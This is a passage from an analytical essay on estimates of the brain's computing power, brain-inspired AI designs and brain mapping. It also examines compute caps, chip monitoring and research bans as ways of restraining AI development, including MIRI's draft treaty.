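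$$10 \times 10^{6} \times 100 = 10^{9} \text{ instructions per second}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by size is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹² instructions per second, a hundred times less than his estimate.

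Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But with a modern program, a 1994 desktop computer could have matched Deep Blue at only tens of millions of instructions per second. Repeating Moravec's check with that program would make Kasparov's brain look about 100,000 times less powerful. The check therefore depended mostly on how good chess programs were in 1997.

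Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals instead. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), and about 100 signals per synapse per second, each carrying about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons seem to do the same work. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end of his range.

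Bostrom expected that if chips kept improving, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He was right about both. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by 2005, and Japan's Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Neither machine came close to human intelligence, because nobody had the software.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a much more careful estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

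- counting the operations needed to model what neurons and synapses do;
- scaling up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did;
- calculating a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit;
- using the rate at which parts of the brain exchange information.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible for the computing power needed to match the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of how much would suffice with the right software, not of the minimum possible. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he met may have leaned towards low figures.

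A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by Carlsmith's central estimate, about $26,000 already buys enough computing power to match a human brain. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and storing that much would take about 1,250 H100s, which hold 80 billion bytes each.

### From running a mind to training one

Carlsmith's figure covers running a finished system, not training one. He gives the example of an image classifier that took a billion times as much compute to train as it uses to classify one picture.

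The simplest way to get a training figure from the brain is to treat growing up as the training run. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a brain has by then done

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times this figure, and that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 460 times. GPT-4 could recall more facts than any adult, but it couldn't carry out a long project that an ordinary employee could.

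One possible explanation is that Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of his plausible range, the lifetime figure rises to 10²⁶, which Grok-3's training reached but GPT-4's did not. At 10²¹ it would be 10³⁰, far more than either model's training used. A second explanation is that the lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. A third is that children learn more efficiently than GPT-4 did. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words while growing up, whereas developers train large language models on trillions.

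Nobody knows how much each of these explanations contributes. GPT-4's training shows that a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough with some methods, but it might be enough with a better one.

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, combined several brain-based figures in a 2020 forecast known as Bio Anchors. She asked how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI summarises her answers:

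| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that waits up to 12 days for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that waits up to 32 years for feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
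| All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are far too low. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple product above, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Without the increase, she reasoned, systems as large as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, would have had a good chance of being transformative already. For the evolution figure, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

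The medians range over thirteen orders of magnitude, so the brain by itself does little to narrow the requirement. Cotra's central date was 2052, with about an 8% chance before 2030. Many forecasters now think that date looks late, but Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes this to her estimate of algorithmic progress rather than to the brain estimates. Cotra had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, mainly because of a study of image classifiers, but they improved about threefold a year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

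A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate mattered more than the brain estimate. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If the target is 10³⁵ FLOP, effective compute reaches it in about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only one or two years. Putting measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model moved its central date to 2030.

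### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based forecasts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, Yudkowsky rejected using the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of only the first. The brain is a single data point, showing how much computing power evolution's design uses. Yudkowsky argued that human builders will work differently and will need less hardware each year as they learn more.

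In his best-known comparison, Yudkowsky likens computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy too differently. He thinks they also use computation too differently for the brain's computing power to show when human-level AI will arrive.

He was also confident that a human-level AI could use less computing than a brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second can use at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate many slow parts by simulating them in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps need the result of the step before.

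Defenders of brain-based forecasts can accept that brains are wasteful, because estimates based on the brain still give a rough upper limit if builders can do better. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route, so it treats the date when somebody can afford to do this as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky replied that this holds only if the brute-force method works at all, and he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His reply is weaker than it was in 2021 because later models went well beyond GPT-3, though developers also changed how they trained them. Nobody has yet shown that scaling up such models leads to human-level AI.

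The energy comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he claimed, because two computers can do the same calculation with very different amounts of energy. The amount of computation is more closely connected to the task, but it also depends on the method used. In chess, better methods cut the computing needed for one level of play by a factor of around 100,000.

Astral Codex Ten's verdict is mixed. By 2026 nobody had found the radically new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought would make Cotra's calculations useless, and progress had come mostly from increases in effective compute, as she assumed. But Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than her central date, and the evidence has shifted toward his view on timing. The blog leaves open whether Cotra's average of many anchors came out well by design or by luck.

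Even a perfect measurement of the brain's computing power would do little to help an AI builder. Learning that the figure is 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rather than 10¹⁵ would improve a forecast, but the builder still wouldn't know what program to write.

### Designs borrowed from the brain

The best example of a useful idea from neuroscience is the convolutional network. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put electrodes into the visual cortex of cats and showed them bars of light. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while others responded to the same angle anywhere within a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that the second kind combined signals from several cells of the first.

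In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a program with alternating layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcode digits. They used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how each parameter should change. The 2012 network AlexNet was much larger but of the same general type.

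About fifty years passed between the research on cats and AlexNet, and AI researchers had adopted the main part of the idea by 1980. AlexNet, in 2012, combined neuroscience from the early 1960s with much more data and computing. So this case gives little support to the claim that AI gets easier every year because neuroscientists learn more every year.

More data can also make the borrowed idea unnecessary. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, which has very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million labelled pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The idea taken from the cat's brain helped mainly when data was scarce, which fits Richard Sutton's case against built-in knowledge.

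Research on reward shows ideas moving in both directions. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a way for programs to learn from rewards, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. The program keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come and corrects it after each step by the prediction error

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}},$$

where *r* is the reward just received. (The usual formula also counts later rewards for slightly less.)

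Suppose a light comes on at random times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. At first the program predicts no juice, so δ is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Once it has learned the pattern, its prediction rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so δ is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, δ is −1.

Wolfram Schultz had recorded neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical, in the brains of monkeys doing a similar task. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that these neurons behaved like δ. They fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they paused if the juice did not arrive. The formula came from psychology and computer science, and later explained a puzzle in neuroscience.

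Twenty years later, brain research again supported an idea that already worked in programs. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved game-playing programs by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar, with some responding as if they expected large rewards and others as if they expected small ones. Such a finding may encourage people to pursue the idea, but it wasn't the source of it.

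### A brain-inspired model under test

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a recent case in which outsiders could check whether the brain-inspired part of a model was responsible for its performance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), at the start-up Sapient Intelligence, gave the model a slow part for abstract planning and a fast part for detailed calculation, and compared this to how brain regions work at different speeds. They trained the model, which had only 27 million parameters, on about 1,000 examples. They reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. Much larger language models had scored lower.

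ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested the model on hidden tasks, and it scored 32%, still a striking result for such a small model. The foundation then removed or replaced parts one at a time. An ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points of the two-speed design. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve its own answer, mattered more. Adding a single round of this raised the score by 13 points.

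ARC Prize also trained the model only on the example grids that came with the test puzzles, without the other training puzzles. The score on the public puzzles fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting the test puzzles rather than from reasoning skills learned elsewhere.

Later in 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological reasoning and used a single network of 7 million parameters that also refined its answers repeatedly. It scored about 45% on the same puzzle set. Refining an answer step by step is an old technique in computing, and people can think of it without studying the brain, though it could still be called brain-like because signals in the brain also travel in loops.

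### Whether language models owe anything to neuroscience

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that neuroscience has driven progress in AI and will do so again. Animals evolved the ability to move around and cope with an unpredictable world over hundreds of millions of years, and humans added language and abstract reasoning very late. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", in which researchers compare an artificial animal's behaviour with that of the living one. They think AI that passes such tests would have the foundation that present systems lack. Their co-author LeCun began his own work with an idea from the visual cortex.

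In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. One part, which he puts at about 96% of the brain's volume, learns nearly everything from experience. The other supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity. If he is right, AI builders need to understand only how the cortex learns, which may be fairly simple, and not what an adult's cortex contains. In later essays he argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that somebody who finds the brain's learning method could build it suddenly and with much less computing.

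Bostrom gave evidence for a similar view in 1998. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. These findings suggest that the cortex begins as a flexible learner and that a few rules might explain much of what it later does. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists might know enough by 2012 to implement those rules on a computer.

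He also doubted that backpropagation would work for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and had more hope for learning rules closer to the brain's. But developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, while neuroscientists still dispute which learning rules the cortex uses.

Language models owe something to early brain science. They build distantly on a 1943 mathematical model of the neuron and on the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s. But their training task, predicting the next token, grew out of statistics and information theory. The transformer's designers wanted a network that could read all parts of a sentence at the same time on graphics chips, and its "attention" mechanism has little in common with the attention psychologists study. Nobody can know how AI would have developed without neuroscience, but most of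 the progress in neural networks since 1990 came from engineering, data and chips.

Byrnes could still be right, because his claim is about a method that nobody has found yet. But the claim rests on an argument about how simple the cortex is, and the recent history of AI offers little support for it. If he is right, understanding the brain would make AI easier to build in one large step, with almost no sign of this in earlier trends.

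### What brain maps can reproduce

Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain as software, based on a detailed scan. It would avoid the need to understand intelligence in general, but somebody would still have to understand neurons well enough to imitate them. A first requirement is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The largest maps so far are still tiny compared with a human brain:

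| Brain or sample | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 | 523 million |
| Whole human brain | None | 86 billion | About 100 trillion |

To map an adult fly's brain, researchers photographed thousands of thin slices of it with an electron microscope. Neural networks traced the neurons, and people corrected the mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) estimates that the corrections took 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

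A wiring diagram of a brain doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how a neuron responds to its inputs, or how chemicals such as dopamine change the behaviour of whole regions. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for about forty years, but it hasn't been enough for anyone to build a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

Simulations of the fly have reproduced some behaviours. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the map the same simple rule, which is to add up its inputs and fire once the total is high enough. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the map to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts for feeding. The simulation also predicted which other neurons take part, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. But the simulation does not include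 learning, hunger or changes of mood.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fixed a simulated network's wiring to match the map of the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in videos. The activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Researchers can therefore predict a good deal about how a circuit works from a map of its wiring and a guess about its purpose. This is much harder when nobody can express that purpose as a training task.

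The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a programme that cost the American government about $100 million. This is about $1,200 per mapped neuron, though much of the money went into developing methods. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and mapped the same piece of tissue. The sample is only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and people have fully checked only a small part of the automatic tracing.

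The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, puts the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to bring a human map under $1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues treat mapping as one of three tasks, because researchers also have to record activity in living brains and turn both kinds of data into a working model.

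Computing power has not been the main obstacle to simulating small nervous systems. A phone today has enough power to simulate the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans, but nobody has made a faithful copy because people don't know in enough detail how its neurons behave. A detailed simulation of the human brain would need far more computing power. In 2005 Blue Brain, a Swiss project run with IBM, set out to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cortex in fine detail on a computer that ran at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole human brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, far beyond the machines of the time.

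Complete data doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip running three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They knew the connections and the state of every transistor, far more than anyone knows about a brain. Disabling certain individual transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but left the other games working. A neuroscientist might have called these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", although they did simple operations that this game happened to need. Other standard methods found real patterns in the chip's activity, but none showed how the chip works.

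Methods that fail on a microprocessor, which people designed to be exact, might do better on brain tissue, which tolerates damage. The experiment is still a useful warning, because brain researchers have no designer's drawings to check their conclusions against.

### Whether brain scanning would lead to AI first

In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky argued that AI would probably come before anyone could emulate a human brain. He reasoned that people would first have weaker versions of the scanning and simulation tools that emulation requires. With these they would learn enough about how the brain works to build an AI, and because they would know which details mattered, they would not need to copy them all.

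So far, AI has advanced much further than brain emulation, as he expected, but not for the reason he gave. The builders of language models did not learn how to make them from brain scans. He also assumes that better tools will let people understand the brain before they can copy it. The fly and microprocessor examples show that people can have an excellent map of a system and still understand very little of it.

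In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned about the same possibility. Research meant to produce emulations could instead produce what he calls neuromorphic AI, built from pieces of the brain's design that its makers only partly understand. An emulation might be relatively safe because it would have human motives, which people have long experience of. Neuromorphic AI might be as capable as a person without having human values, and it might be harder to analyse than an AI designed from scratch. Bostrom thought it could be worse than either of these, so speeding up emulation research might be dangerous even if emulations themselves were safe.

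His worry assumes that brain research can produce powerful AI, and the past thirty years give only weak support for that. The evidence that AI helps brain research is much stronger. Convolutional networks traced the fly's neurons through the microscope images, and AI also supplied the unknown connection strengths in the model of the fly's visual system. In the MICrONS programme, researchers trained a network on recordings from many mice, and it could then predict how neurons would respond to new kinds of images.

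A complete map of the human brain to copy may be impossible without much better AI. At the rate of human correction the fly brain map needed, a mouse brain would take about 17,000 person-years and a human brain about 20 million, so tracing programs would have to work with almost no human correction.

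## What this means for restraining AI

According to the old argument, any restraint on AI must tighten every year or fail. That was easier to defend when people could do most AI research on ordinary computers. Now the most capable models are trained in data centres full of specialised chips. But methods that make training cheaper still spread through papers and software, and a law based on chip counts would not stop that.

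### Joy's oath and McGinnis's reply

In April 2000 Bill Joy, of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He expected AI to bring large benefits but thought the risk of losing control of it outweighed them. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should abandon the technologies that could lead to AI they can't control. He suggested that scientists and engineers swear a kind of Hippocratic oath not to do AI research that could lead to machines able to displace humanity.

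In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, replied that no such programme could work. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which international bodies already struggle to control. Only a few technologies go into a bomb, and building one takes infrastructure that few besides states can afford. There are many possible routes to AI with human-level general abilities, he wrote, and people will probably find more. The research "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. Scientists also can't tell which discoveries will advance AI, so even those who took Joy's oath wouldn't know how to keep it. McGinnis concluded that nobody could verify a global ban, and that a government would struggle to enforce one even on its own residents.

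He also doubted that people would want to comply. Companies would pay researchers well for advances, and many governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, because computing matters so much to defence. If only the United States gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it. He wanted the government to fund research on AI that would not harm people, with expert panels choosing the projects, as in American medical research.

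McGinnis limited his claim to "current technology and current geopolitics", and the claim fairly described the technology of 2010. Even two years later, a university team needed only two graphics chips to train AlexNet.

### What has changed since 2010

Frontier AI models can no longer be trained in a garage. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about 1,000 years to do that much computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Finishing within two months would take about 100,000 of these chips, along with a building and a power supply large enough to run them.

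Research on methods still needs much less hardware than training a frontier model does. Eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations that Barnett studied. Researchers could therefore often still find more efficient methods in McGinnis's garage, though it is now far too small for training a frontier model.

His point about many routes is harder to judge. Since 2012 nearly all the leading systems have come from one route, training neural networks with more and more data and chips. This makes them easier to monitor, but it doesn't show there are no other routes. If somebody discovered the brain's learning method, as Steven Byrnes expects, a regulator who had prepared only for data centres would have no warning.

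McGinnis was right that nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. The designers of the transformer were trying to improve machine translation. An official who read their 2017 paper would have had little reason to expect it to lead to systems that write most of Anthropic's code.

### Counting chips instead of judging research

Supporters of compute governance, or regulating AI through the computing it needs, reply that a government doesn't have to define AI research if it can count the machines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) sets out the advantages. Training requires a measurable amount of compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand and an inspector can verify afterwards. More training compute also generally makes a model more capable, though with occasional surprises.

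Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. They work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and their paper includes a full draft treaty. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain, but they still think governments could monitor chip production.

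Chips that people already own are harder to track, especially in small groups. The table below combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about this with the time each group would need for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that methods improve threefold a year for five years, so the same result takes 1/243 as much compute.

| H100s in one place | How hard to find | Time needed today | Time needed in five years |
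|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 58 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 19 months | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 16 years | 24 days |
| 100 | Starting to get difficult | 160 years | 8 months |
| 16 | Hard | 990 years | 4 years |

Today, any group of chips that could finish the run in a reasonable time is easy to find. In five years, a thousand chips could finish it in less than a month, and nobody knows whether intelligence agencies could find them. The chips would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could afford.

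The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules tied to training compute may quickly go out of date because an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing used to run it, neither of which is included in a count of training FLOP.

### How long a compute cap lasts

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 500 times the cap. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the capability comes within the cap after

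$$t = \frac{\ln 500}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

The table gives the result for researchers' estimates of efficiency growth, and the time until the capability takes less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. The last column uses the idea-production equation and assumes that research effort doubles every year until the cap takes effect and then stops growing, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

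| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until within the cap | Years until no approval is needed | Years until within the cap if research effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.8 | 71 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The old argument is therefore right about a compute cap used alone. At threefold growth, the cap would have to be below 10²² FLOP after a little over four years to keep the capability out of reach.

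At the lower rates of efficiency growth, slowing research extends the cap's life much more than lowering the cap does. If efficiency triples each year, a cap ten times lower lasts about two years longer, whereas freezing research effort adds about 65 years. If efficiency grows sixtyfold each year, the freeze adds only about 14 months, because efficiency could grow that fast only if new ideas were barely getting harder to find. A cap with a research freeze could therefore last for generations or less than three years, depending on which of the disputed efficiency rates is correct.

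The two highest rates may not apply under a cap, because they come from a period when small developers could distil ever stronger models. They could still use distillation to gain existing capabilities under a cap, but nobody would be training stronger models for them to copy.

However, progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same invention cut it by a factor of 352 at a larger scale. A discovery of that size would at once shorten the time the cap remains effective by more than five years.

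Cheaper training has two effects, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). More people can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and developers can get more capability from the compute they already have (the performance effect). Because the largest developers also benefit from the performance effect, they will usually reach a dangerous capability before anyone else, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

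A cap on training compute would delay a dangerous capability, but on its own it would also leave less warning between the capability's first appearance and its spread, because it takes away the largest developers' advantage in compute. Once the capability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the cap allows, everyone who knows the best methods and is allowed to train a model that large can reach it at about the same time. The training run would cost about $830,000 at the $3 an hour that Andrej Karpathy paid for each H100.

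### Limiting research as well

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Their treaty would start with the United States and China and aim to include every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so nobody can recall them.

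Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. At realistic speeds, 16 of these chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored set would need a long time to exceed the cap.

At first, the treaty's inspection rules would let either the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. A country must open a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council orders the inspection by consensus, and those two countries are the council's only initial members. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

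The rules on research have the problem McGinnis described. The draft restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people) or undermine verification. The restricted research includes ways to "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for such systems, ways to train them outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

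*Article VIII* is a stricter version of the same rules, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement in frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI more efficient.

Both versions face the difficulty of defining AI research. The milder wording would probably allow a method that saves 5% of training compute, since that is hardly dramatic. But 22 such savings together cut the compute to less than a third. Legal training runs above 10²² FLOP could not use the methods until officials approved them, while a secret project could use them without approval. The stricter wording covers each of these savings, but it also covers an engineer's work on making a chatbot cheaper to run.

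Both versions leave doubtful cases to a new office, which would decide which research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Its officials would have to guess which discoveries will matter. They might also have to regulate neuroscience, since Scher and colleagues mention connectomics, or brain mapping, as a field the treaty could later restrict. Brain maps have done very little for AI so far, so restricting them now would greatly hinder neuroscience for almost no gain in safety.

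Yudkowsky and Soares defend a research ban in *Why a research ban?*, part of If Anyone Builds It. They mainly fear a discovery that would let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Governments would then need much more intrusive controls, and those controls would fail sooner. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they expect a ban on publishing new ones to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They expect that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

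The 99.9% figure is a guess, and its meaning depends on how many people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that several million to tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. One person in a thousand is five people in the first group and thousands or tens of thousands in the second. The ban could slow progress a lot if progress depends on company staff, but the police would have far more people to find if many outsiders could contribute.

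Yudkowsky was once much more doubtful about laws. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. He answered that, without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he didn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He would instead have set up a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AI without publishing their results.

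The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Computers are still everywhere, but those that can train a frontier model are in only a few places, so a law could control them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that better algorithms will make ordinary computers sufficient, as Yudkowsky had assumed in the interview.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues let people go on using existing models because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that once a model could automate a large part of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. That assumption about existing models is already doubtful, since a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. If existing models can do a substantial share of research, research effort can grow even if the number of human researchers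 is frozen, and the long delays in the last column of the cap table become much less likely.

### Policing a ban, and what happens when it ends

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied the compute behind AI innovations) both objected to the policing that a lasting ban would need. Belrose feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably fail without a worldwide police state, though he allowed that even a police state might be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

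If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the arithmetic supports Scher and colleagues. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s about two months today would take a single H100 the same time in ten and a half years. Scher and colleagues agree that governments should not monitor everybody's computers and doubt that governments could, so they would rather restrict the work of a few thousand researchers now. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny than these restrictions would, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could have unrivalled power.

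Belrose also expected a pause to make progress more sudden once it ended, which is the usual worry about a computing overhang. Eli Lifland and three colleagues share this concern about international agreements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). They call chips left unused under an agreement "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if the agreement broke down.

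A country that left the treaty with one percent of the world's existing AI computing capacity, equivalent to about 171,000 H100s, could train a model of today's frontier size, using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 34 days. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips, which might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding its supply. They decided to let people keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think governments can monitor how people use it. Their draft would instead allow limits on how many new chips companies make each year.

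Slowing chip improvement would also limit the overhang. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that this is more feasible than people assume, because a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and very few companies can build one. At the recent rate, the price-performance of chips would improve 54-fold in ten years. A ten-year pause that also stopped chip improvement would prevent that gain, though companies could still stockpile existing chips. It would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, since the same factories make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

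### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, thinks people give up on restraint too easily. In her view, they treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They count a pause that can't last forever as no pause at all, and they call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project.

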